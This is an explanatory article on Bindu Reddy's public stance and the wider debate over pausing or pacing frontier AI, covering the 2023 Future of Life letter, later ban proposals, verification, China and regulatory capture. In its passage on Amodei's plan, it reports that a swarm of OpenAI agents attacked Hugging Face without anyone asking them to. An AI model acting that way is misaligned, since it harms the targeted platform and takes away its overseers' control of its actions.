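# Bindu Reddy on the 2023 AI Pause Letter and Later Calls to Halt AI

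## The 2023 letter, later calls to stop, and Reddy's public record

Bindu Reddy is the co-founder and chief executive of Abacus.AI, a San Francisco company that sells AI assistants and agents to businesses. She is a prominent advocate of open-source AI, by which she usually means models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Since 2023, several campaigns have asked companies and governments to stop or slow work on the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Opponents of a halt usually argue that nobody could enforce it, that China would gain from it, that it would protect the companies already in the lead, and that it would delay useful progress. Reddy has made some of these arguments in public, though not always about a halt.

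The campaigns call for different things. A pause is a temporary stop to training AI models above a stated level of capability. A ban is a legal prohibition on building a kind of AI, with no fixed end date. A strong objection to a ban may be a weak objection to a six-month pause, and the reverse also happens, so the details of each proposal matter more than the slogans suggest.

### What the letter asked for

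The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit think tank that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, started the public argument with its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter is dated 22 March 2023 and reached the press a week later. By 29 March it had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the strongest model on the market, about two weeks earlier.

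The signatories called on "all AI labs" to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly.

The letter argued that AI systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, and that laboratories were racing to build stronger ones that not even their makers could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It said society should allow such systems only once it had good grounds for confidence that their effects would be positive and their risks manageable, with stronger grounds required for more powerful systems. It also cited OpenAI's recent statement that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced efforts to limit the growth of the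 computing power they use for new models, and the signatories said that point had come.

Under the letter's proposal, laboratories and independent experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols. Outside auditors would check compliance, and any system that followed the protocols was to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter contains no test for meeting this demanding standard. In a footnote, the institute cited as a precedent the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but those principles require only that AI systems "do not pose unreasonable safety risk". The letter's wording requires developers to prove that their systems pose no risk worth worrying about, rather than requiring critics to identify a risk and argue that it is unreasonable.

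Alongside the protocols, the signatories wanted regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, audits and certification, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) acknowledged that this work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and said that the pause could help to gather the political will for it.

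According to the same FAQ, the request concerned "a very small pool of actors" with the means to train something beyond GPT-4. The signatories did not ask for a halt to all AI research and development, or for anyone to withdraw a product already on sale. A university laboratory, a start-up adapting an existing model or a hospital using one could have carried on as before. The letter itself describes the pause as a step back from a race to ever-larger models, not a pause on AI development in general, so it is a mistake to attack it as a plan to stop AI.

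The proposal still had two weak points, its threshold and its verification. "More powerful than GPT-4" is not a quantity. The institute suggested in the FAQ that the total computation spent on a training run is a good stand-in for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some figure, but it did not name one. The signatories also wanted a verifiable pause without saying how anyone would verify it. Tracking computing power might have made verification possible, but it was among the things still to be built.

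The insistence on "all key actors" came from the institute's belief that the leading laboratories would have liked a pause but kept going because each feared the others. If so, a public promise by all of them at once would have removed that pressure, while a laboratory that promised alone would only have lost its place. This is a standard account of a race that nobody wants to be in, but the only evidence the institute offered for it was the company leaders' public acknowledgements of risk.

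### What happened next

Someone shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, and pranksters added false names before the institute had its checks in place. The institute's staff had written the letter in consultation with AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Most signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign, and some later qualified their support.

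Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly survey of AI news, collected responses to the letter in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023). Some critics expected it to do harm, and others expected it to do nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, argued in *Time* that it asked for too little. Even readers who shared the institute's fears had doubts. Stein-Perlman (2023) posted a copy of the text to a forum for effective altruists as *FLI open letter*. Some commenters there worried about crying wolf, and one was wary of risking reputation on a proposal that might not be well thought through when political interest was likely to grow anyway. Others thought the timing was ideal because GPT-4 was still fresh in people's minds.

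Will Aldred, a commenter in the same discussion, cited press reports that Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, had incorporated a company called X.AI on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the letter, and had secured thousands of Nvidia processors for it. Aldred had also signed the letter and still thought it did more good than harm. Musk's conduct is awkward for the campaign because it fits the suspicion that some signatories wanted their rivals to wait while they caught up, although it fits the institute's own account of the AI race about equally well.

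The institute's page listed 31,810 signatories in August 2026. No laboratory paused. Six months after the letter was published, Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop the companies, and that their executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) wrote for the institute in *The Pause Letter* that the companies "have not paused. If anything they have sped up".

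Aguirre also listed what governments had done in those twelve months. President Biden had signed an executive order directing developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration on safe AI at a summit in Britain, and the European Parliament had passed the EU's AI Act. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. The EU had been working on its law since 2021, and GPT-4 and ChatGPT would have alarmed legislators even without the letter. The letter plausibly made it easier for politicians to talk about the subject, but it did not persuade any company to pause.

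### Later calls

The institute's next large campaign was its *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task, until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that the work can proceed safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". Unlike the 2023 letter's six-month pause, this is a ban in the sense given above, with conditions for lifting it but no end date. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 signatories soon after the launch, and the institute's site later showed 134,015, more than four times the total for the 2023 letter.

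In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means slowing frontier AI development through agreed, verifiable steps, without necessarily stopping it. The 2023 letter, by contrast, came largely from people outside the laboratories it addressed.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits, according to a November 2026 *Reason* article, "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI". It would also pause advanced AI development.

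The protest group PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023, demonstrates and lobbies for an international pause on training frontier AI models until developers can prove safety. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, credits it with no policy victories so far. Stop AI, a smaller American group known for blocking the doors of AI company offices, wants a permanent ban on AI that matches human abilities in all areas.

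The demands have therefore become stricter in one respect since 2023. The pause proposed in the first letter concerned the next training run and would have expired by the autumn unless someone renewed it. The superintelligence statement and the Sanders–Casar bill target a kind of system, and they put the burden on those who want to build it to show why the prohibition should end. "Pacing the Frontier" is the exception, and arguments that a full stop is impossible apply much less to it.

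### Reddy's career and interests

Reddy came to this debate from product management. At Google she ran product for Google Apps, which included Docs, Spreadsheets, Slides, Sites and Blogger. She then co-founded Post Intelligence, a deep-learning company for social media influencers, which Uber bought. At Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, she was general manager for AI verticals, and her team launched Amazon Personalize, which recommends products, and Amazon Forecast, which predicts figures such as demand. Her next company, Abacus.AI, has raised over $90 million from investors including Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. She also helped create LiveBench, a benchmark whose questions change regularly so that models cannot rely on memorised answers. She calls herself an "open source AI zealot".

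Reddy's company, Abacus.AI, runs a platform that sends each task to whichever model suits it. The platform chooses among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and the company's own, Dracarys and Smaug, which it makes by further training existing models. Abacus.AI was not in the "very small pool" that the 2023 letter addressed, and a pause would not have required it to stop anything, but it would have had to sell GPT-4-level models for longer. Reddy therefore has a commercial reason to want better models from others, especially cheap ones. This doesn't refute her arguments, but it is relevant to assessing them, as is the more familiar point that large laboratories have their own reasons for favouring particular rules.

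### What Reddy has said

Reddy has not commented on the 2023 letter, the superintelligence statement, "Pacing the Frontier" or the Sanders–Casar bill in any known post or interview. Her view of a halt has to be inferred from what she has said on related questions, chiefly in a November 2023 post on regulation and two promotional pieces from early 2026.

*AI #38* (Mowshowitz, 2023) quotes the Reddy post closest in time to the letter. Reddy had given GPT-4 a hard task and reported that it "blatantly lies and hallucinates". She concluded that large language models are "simply glorified next word predictors", that ChatGPT is "nowhere near human level intelligence", and that the exchange was "more proof that we shouldn't be regulating AI prematurely".

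Reddy's premise contradicts the institute's claim in the letter that current systems were becoming human-competitive at general tasks. She saw no sign of this in the best of them. Her conclusion does not necessarily follow from that premise. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied that he had been making the same complaint for years but saw it as a reason for rules, because people will use unreliable systems anyway. Mowshowitz thought she was underrating the models, and added that the whole purpose of regulation was to govern the development of more capable future ones.

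Mowshowitz's reply is the one that matters for a pause, because the 2023 letter was about the models that would follow GPT-4. A list of GPT-4's mistakes counts against the letter only if it also shows that the next models would make similar ones. To show that, Reddy needed a reason to think the method had reached its limits. The phrase "glorified next word predictors" hints at such a reason but doesn't give one.

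How far her opposition went is uncertain. The word "prematurely" leaves room for regulation later, but Mowshowitz judged from this post and others that she would not support regulating AI "under almost any circumstances". He was an opponent, though he had read many of her posts.

By early 2026, Reddy expected far more of AI than a glorified autocomplete could do. In an interview with Tom White, GeekWire's *Bindu Reddy on Open-Source AI, Model Preferences, and the Agentic Future*, she forecast that AI would automate most white-collar work between 2026 and 2028, and that robots would take over blue-collar work between 2027 and 2030. Yet she was no keener on caution. When White asked for the biggest risk of failing to embrace openness, she said it was being "paralyzed by hypothetical scenarios while our competitors are shipping, iterating, and open-sourcing". She mainly meant Chinese competitors.

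This reply is the closest Reddy has come on record to a verdict on stopping AI, though she was answering a question about open source. She also said in it that she had been "initially sympathetic to AI safety concerns" but lost that sympathy when the predicted disasters did not happen. She did not say when her view changed, but given her posts eight months after the letter, she cannot have favoured early regulation for long.

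In 2023 she thought it was too early for rules because the models were weak. In 2026 the models were strong, and she warned against hesitating because nothing terrible had happened and rivals were moving fast. The two positions are compatible, since a person can learn that a technology is more powerful than it looked and less dangerous than others feared. But she can no longer argue that the models are weak, so her later case depends on the lack of serious harm so far and on the competition with China.

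The other piece from early 2026, KDnuggets' February profile *Bindu Reddy*, presents her as aware of deepfakes, misinformation and algorithmic bias. It says she believes large corporations have strong incentives to deal with these problems because they want to keep their market position and avoid a backlash. If the paraphrase is fair, she would leave a good part of the job to the companies. Existing products already cause all three harms. The profile does not name loss of control over more advanced systems, the fear behind much of the 2023 letter, among the risks. It also includes her case for open source and a remark that OpenAI once held back GPT-3 as too dangerous.

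Neither piece is independent journalism. KDnuggets labels its profile "Sponsored Content", and GeekWire states that its newsroom and editorial staff had no part in the interview, which it ran as contributor content. The interview also has a promotional introduction, which says that betting against Reddy's vision "seems increasingly unwise". Both pieces are reasonable evidence of the opinions she was content to see in print, but poor evidence of their accuracy or influence. Nobody in either piece asks her about a pause or about the objection that Marcus and Mowshowitz raised in 2023.

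## Whether a pause could be enforced, and what China would do

Reddy's warning about hesitating while competitors ship belongs to a longer argument, which other opponents of a pause have made more fully. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A pause binds only the developers who accept it.
2. Nobody can reliably check that they are complying.
3. Rivals, above all in China, would carry on.
4. So a pause would cost the United States its lead without making anyone safer.

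According to the KDnuggets profile, Reddy has warned that if China overtakes the United States in AI over the next few years, talented people will move there instead, the dollar will stop being the reserve currency, and the whole venture capital and stock market system will collapse. In her account, China would become the sole superpower, with an automated military and economy. The profile contains no argument for these four outcomes and does not link them to a pause.

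The warning is about the consequences of losing, which is a separate question from whether a pause would cause the loss. A person could fully believe the warning and still support a pause that China joins, or one short enough to leave the United States ahead.

The warning itself is also open to challenge. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, how large the lead would be and how long it would last. He also asks how a marginal advantage in models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh these other factors, he doubts that the United States would necessarily still control it. Bauschard was criticizing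 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, but his questions are harder for Reddy to answer because her forecast also covers the reserve currency and the stock market.

### Why companies keep going

Unlike a voluntary pause, which binds only the companies that agree to it, a law binds every company in the country that passes it. For legislation, the first premise therefore holds only for companies in other countries.

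In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and two colleagues described the race much as the Future of Life Institute did. They wrote that competition can drive developers to release systems they have not made safe. If they are right, a company's refusal to stop on its own is weak evidence that it would refuse if the others stopped too.

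The companies now describe their position in similar terms. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause development if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage. It warned that one-sided slowdowns could backfire if less cautious developers carried on (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026). At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though Siddiqui thought agreement might be difficult (*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026).

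Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, adds that a company can accept delays and extra monitoring only if it is ahead. If the leaders paused, he argues, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would run bigger risks. (Mechanize, a technology company, sponsored the post. Decker says his views are independent of it.) His argument is a good objection to the leaders stopping alone, but it has much less force against a rule that also stops the trailing companies.

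### Checking compliance

The 2023 letter gave no method of verification, but the proposals made since then are much more specific.

The main proposal for verifying a slowdown is to put inspectors inside the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down and cites as a precedent bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone else and has since begun working with such evaluators.

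In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, Amodei added a "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly stronger new model to improve future ones. A company could break this rule without releasing anything, so outsiders might never notice, and enforcement would depend heavily on people inside the company.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, wants to limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, prefers such caps to blocking models until their safety catches up with their capabilities. He supports giving governments the power to block a model, but expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature. A cap can be set as a number, unlike the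 2023 letter's threshold of "more powerful than GPT-4".

The claim that nobody can check compliance with a pause is weaker than it was in 2023, at least for companies that let evaluators in. But an evaluator at Anthropic's offices learns nothing about a data centre in China, and Amodei says verification is a serious difficulty in any deal with authoritarian governments.

An opposite worry is that enforcement might be too powerful. Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) argues that a global pause that achieves its supporters' goals is unlikely. It separately argues that the global institutions needed to enforce one would raise the risk of permanent tyranny to an unacceptable level. The strength of this second objection depends on the scheme. Inspecting a handful of companies would not require anything like a world government, but an open-ended ban that had to reach every large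 computer on Earth would be closer to what Belrose fears.

### If China does not slow down

Opponents often respond to a proposal for a joint pause as though America would stop alone. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, is about this confusion. The supporter keeps explaining that America and China would both stop training new models while people went on using the existing ones, and the opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead. The supporter does grant that China might refuse, or might agree and then cheat in secret, and a joint pause has to meet those objections.

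Amodei's September plan calls for pacing AI development, which he says "does not mean halting model training". He thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without anyone asking them to. He argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

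Most of Amodei's plan does not depend on Beijing, so it could proceed even if China kept going. The evaluators need only a company's consent. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Coordination with authoritarian states would follow only "to the extent this is possible". As Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. The export controls are meant to hold China back while American companies take more care.

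This didn't satisfy people who worry about losing the race. Leavy (2026) titled an article *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei maintains that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead, but that looks difficult on his own figures. He puts American companies "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A slowdown of a year or two is longer than that, so Chinese developers would reach the dangerous level first unless the controls also delay China by a year or so or China agrees to slow down.

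Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any lead the United States could have over China, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He advises pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States is serious, and then negotiating hard. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

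Amodei rejects the first move. In November he wrote that pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build the technology first. A week later Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that he would support a pause on frontier development if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. These statements are consistent if he doubts that anyone can meet the condition. His underlying disagreement with Lifland is about how much time safety needs. If a few extra months are enough, a country with a sufficient lead can slow down without falling behind, but if safety needs many years, the concern about China becomes a reason to seek a treaty.

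### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, and by July officials expected a first meeting before Xi's visit to the United States in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). During that visit, the White House announced steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his November essay.

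None of this limits what either country may train. A hotline helps after an accident, but it doesn't let either government count the other's training runs. Still, there was no dialogue of this kind under the Trump administration a year earlier, so it would be rash to assume China will always refuse.

Specialists disagree about how far the talks should go. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want a modest exchange of technical practice on topics such as cybersecurity, which would exclude export controls and anything resembling arms control. They note that a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, is more ambitious, arguing that China will never sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place and that the United States should use the threat of "throttling" to obtain a mutual deal.

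That complicates Amodei's plan, which combines an offer of cooperation with controls meant to keep China behind. Beijing has already objected to the combination. Stan reported that China's commerce ministry condemned the September essay, and the article's headline compares the plan to a Cold War script.

### Pausing first and reviewing later

Most versions of the China argument are based on the assumption that a country or company that stops will not start again. Under a conditional pause, however, one party stops but starts again if the others do not follow.

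The idea became prominent through a dispute about Alexander's essay *Against SURA*. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is Alexander's name for the view that safety-minded companies, employees and countries should stop regardless of what their rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, understands Alexander to think that a global pause is the best outcome but probably won't happen. If it doesn't, in Alexander's view, much of the remaining hope lies with the more careful companies being ahead when the dangerous systems arrive, which they can't be if they have stopped.

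Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied that Alexander had picked the weakest kind of unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defended a version in which a leading laboratory announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. The laboratory defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is far easier than defining one for a whole industry, and offers to adapt the terms as others join. Its researchers move to safety work and products instead of losing their jobs. If the pause doesn't lead others to stop, the laboratory resumes training.

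In a later reply that Pace (2026) quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander said his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause that the most safety-minded companies arranged among themselves. He rejects stopping without a plan for what to do if the race continues. His critics find his fallback alarming. Vitalik Buterin (2026) argued in *Contra Scott on SURA* that it is in practice the same as openly racing, since both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys" and should therefore get there first.

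Irving's reply rebuts the claim that any unilateral pause gives the lead away, but it doesn't show that anyone would follow. He also concedes that a conditional pause like the one he proposes requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do. At the review, the company would have to decide whether a competitor had really stopped or only said so. Without inspectors on the other side it would be guessing, and there would always be a case for waiting another month.

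A company risks less of its lead if it continues a pause only when its rivals join. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival, and the rival gains a month for every month it keeps working while the American company pauses. An unconditional six-month pause would use up the whole lead if the rival kept working. If the company instead reviews the pause after two months, finds that nobody has followed and resumes work, it is still four months ahead. If the rival paused at the same time, the lead is still six months and the pause can continue.

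In practice, a company that pauses rarely stops everything. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first large stage of training, until at least January 2027. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. The company tied the delay to its own standards of security and safety rather than to what its rivals did, so it was not a conditional pause. The rest of Anthropic's research continued, and Lifland's group estimates that such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day waiting period for every new model, which would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up. If those estimates are right,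 the six-week delay barely reduced Anthropic's lead and added almost no time for safety.

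## Whether a pause would protect the leading companies

Reddy wants open-source and decentralised AI because she fears that a few companies will otherwise control the technology. Some opponents of a halt have a similar fear and object that a pause would protect the companies already in front. They often conflate two claims. The first is that the pause itself helps the leaders. The second is that the licences, tests and liability rules that follow a pause help them, because large companies can bear the cost and the makers of open models can't. Reddy has not applied either claim to a pause in any known statement, but her case for open models explains why the second would worry her.

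### Reddy's case for open models

In the KDnuggets profile, Reddy says open models prevent monopolies, drive innovation through competition, keep data private and spread capability across more organisations. She argues the point about monopolies more fully in the GeekWire interview. She says a business that relies only on closed models is "at the mercy of providers" for its prices and terms of service, but it can adapt an open model and run it on its own machines. She cites mobile app stores as a warning about this kind of dependence.

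The point about dependence is a good one, since a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it after the maker raises its prices or closes down. The privacy argument is narrower, because a customer who rents an open model from a hosting service still sends data to somebody else.

The monopoly argument has a gap, because having a model does not give anyone the means to train the next one. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that people can use an open-weight model but not improve on it as a frontier laboratory would. In April 2026 the ten best open-weight models all came from Chinese laboratories, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Open weights spread the use of AI widely, but a few developers still make the models and could stop giving them away.

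### The six-month forecast

In the same interview, from early 2026, Reddy predicted that open models would probably match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 within six months. At the time, Opus 4.5 was her favourite model for difficult reasoning.

On public benchmarks she was right, with months to spare. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compared open and closed models on four tests of long tasks such as programming and web research. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat Opus 4.5's combined score in April, 4.8 months after Opus 4.5 came out. That month, the best open models scored 54 on Artificial Analysis's general index, and the leading closed models scored 57 to 60. A year earlier the scores had been 22 and 35.

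Open models did worse on less public tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it about eight months behind the frontier. On benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model matched Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, but on a private test of rewriting software tools in other programming languages, it scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. This is a reason to be careful with benchmarks that developers can train for, though it doesn't refute Reddy's forecast, which was about a different closed model and had until the summer to come true. Cloutier and colleagues are also careful, saying that their composite may rank the newer Kimi K3 above Anthropic's Fable 5 but that they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

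Reddy also said that the gap was closing every month. This is a separate prediction, because open models could always match closed ones six months late without the gap narrowing. Alexander thinks closed models have stayed about six months ahead for several years. Cloutier and colleagues instead find that open developers have taken half as long to catch up in each new generation of models as in the one before. In either case, a six-month pause by the leaders alone could use up most of their lead.

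### Who gains from the pause itself

The 2023 letter would have stopped work on anything more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI already had GPT-4, so it would have had to pause while everyone else trained models up to the same level. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a blog post from 30 March 2023, Diomidis Spinellis criticized the letter for mainly targeting OpenAI and giving time to competitors that GPT-4 had caught unprepared, many of which employed people who had signed it.

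That is nearly the opposite of the usual complaint about incumbents, and later evidence supports Spinellis on the direction of the effect. Open-weight developers in particular were far below the limit. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues used for that period, Meta's Llama 2, the first open model to approach the frontier, scored 39.9 in mid-2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4, scored 75.7, and no open model matched it until July 2024. A six-month pause would have ended long before any of these developers had to stop.

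OpenAI would still have benefited from a pause. Competitors could have matched GPT-4 but not surpassed it, and OpenAI could have kept selling the model and improving the products around it. But a company with the best model and a plan for a better one gives up more by stopping than a company trying to catch up.

Spinellis thought a sincere letter would have set a much lower threshold and asked for a longer pause. A lower threshold would have covered more of the research that worried the signatories. But it would also have strongly protected OpenAI by freezing its rivals below GPT-4 while OpenAI kept its product on the market. The effect of a pause on competition therefore depends mostly on the threshold, which favours followers if it is set at the level of the best existing model and companies already above it if it is set much lower.

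The antitrust suit of September 2026 is about a slowdown that several leaders endorse together. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued on behalf of all such subscribers. The plaintiffs say the agreement took shape largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on pacing and Altman, Musk (who runs SpaceXAI) and Demis Hassabis (the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind) publicly agreed with it. They argue that rivals short-change their customers by agreeing to improve their products more slowly than competition would require.

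A joint pause would work economically like a cartel. Each company spends heavily to avoid losing customers to the others, so if they all slow down together, each saves money and none falls behind. This works less well when outsiders can keep going. Artificial Analysis found in April that the top open models offered comparable performance at between one-sixth and half of the price, so a cartel of closed laboratories would soon have had trouble keeping its customers. The plaintiffs also have to show an agreement, and four executives publicly praising an idea may not amount to one.

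Their complaint does not cover a pause imposed by law, and they say they have no objection to companies asking Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver covering safety talks, and Altman had replied that OpenAI need not wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant such companies an exemption. The 2023 letter asked first for a voluntary pause by every laboratory and then for a government moratorium, though an antitrust lawyer would probably have preferred the reverse order.

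### How the rules that follow could help large companies

The claim about rules is stronger. Proposals for a pause usually let developers resume once they pass some kind of test, and the 2023 letter asked for audits, certification and legal liability. To meet such requirements, a developer needs evaluators, lawyers, security staff and enough money to wait for a decision, and much of this costs about the same whatever the size of the company. Suppose it costs $20 million to certify a model. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that takes in $40 million. The start-up may give up, sell itself or build on a model that a larger company has already certified, which would leave the larger company with one less competitor.

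Developers of open-weight models have a second difficulty, which money does not solve. Regulators may want a company to monitor how customers use its model, cut off abusers and withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous. A company can do all of this if its model runs only on its own servers. In the summer of 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). No government could have taken a model offline this way if it had already been copied to thousands of private machines.

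Liability works in a similar way. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) described growing support for holding AI companies responsible for harm even when they weren't negligent, as many places do with tiger owners. He warned that this could curtail open-source development. A company that sells access can raise its prices to cover the risk and refuse suspicious customers, while a developer that gives its model away would be liable for harm caused by people it doesn't know and doesn't charge.

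Legislators can remove much of the first difficulty by exempting small developers. They could also regulate what people do with AI instead of the models, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that rules on use can be just as burdensome, because they raise costs for every business that adopts a model. The second is harder to remove. Regulators might test whether a model stays safe after someone tampers with it. The wording of the test would be the same for everyone, but passing would be much harder for an open-weight model.

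### The argument over regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Scholars generally add that the result must be bad for the public, so lobbying for a rule that is good for the public is not capture, even if the company profits from it.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic had lobbied, and it has backed state AI laws and proposed a regulator, modelled on the one for aviation, to screen advanced models before release.

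A leading company also has competitors to worry about. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observed that the big American laboratories were warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models were reducing their commercial advantage. The reduction was still modest that summer. Fortune (2026) reported that 6.1% of the AI-buying businesses tracked by the payments company Ramp paid for platforms that offer open models in July, up from 4.5% in January, and that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated.

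President Trump drew the opposite conclusion from the same lobbying. In September he asked why the industry's leaders would want regulation that, if strongly implemented, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He and Sacks could both be right about different rules, since a light licence might help a large company and a strict one might ruin it. Anyone who accuses the leaders of wanting regulation for profit therefore needs to specify which regulation they mean.

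The dispute intensified in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and officials in Washington considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It made much the same case as Reddy about competition, access and customers' control of their own systems. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* that about 25 companies had signed when Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter on 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August, including Amazon, Nvidia, Y Combinator and the Linux Foundation, but not Abacus.AI.

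Google and OpenAI signed a little late, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that had declined. Their signatures are some evidence against the idea that the incumbents are united in wanting to suppress open models, though signing a letter requires very little of a company. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* that Sacks and others took Anthropic's absence as further evidence that it was using safety to defend its business.

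Amodei answered on Anthropic's website three days after the letter. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He admitted that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would shield companies like his from competition, but said this had never been his goal. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, mandatory safety tests for the most capable models, open or closed, and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Start-ups and universities with less capable models would be exempt from the tests.

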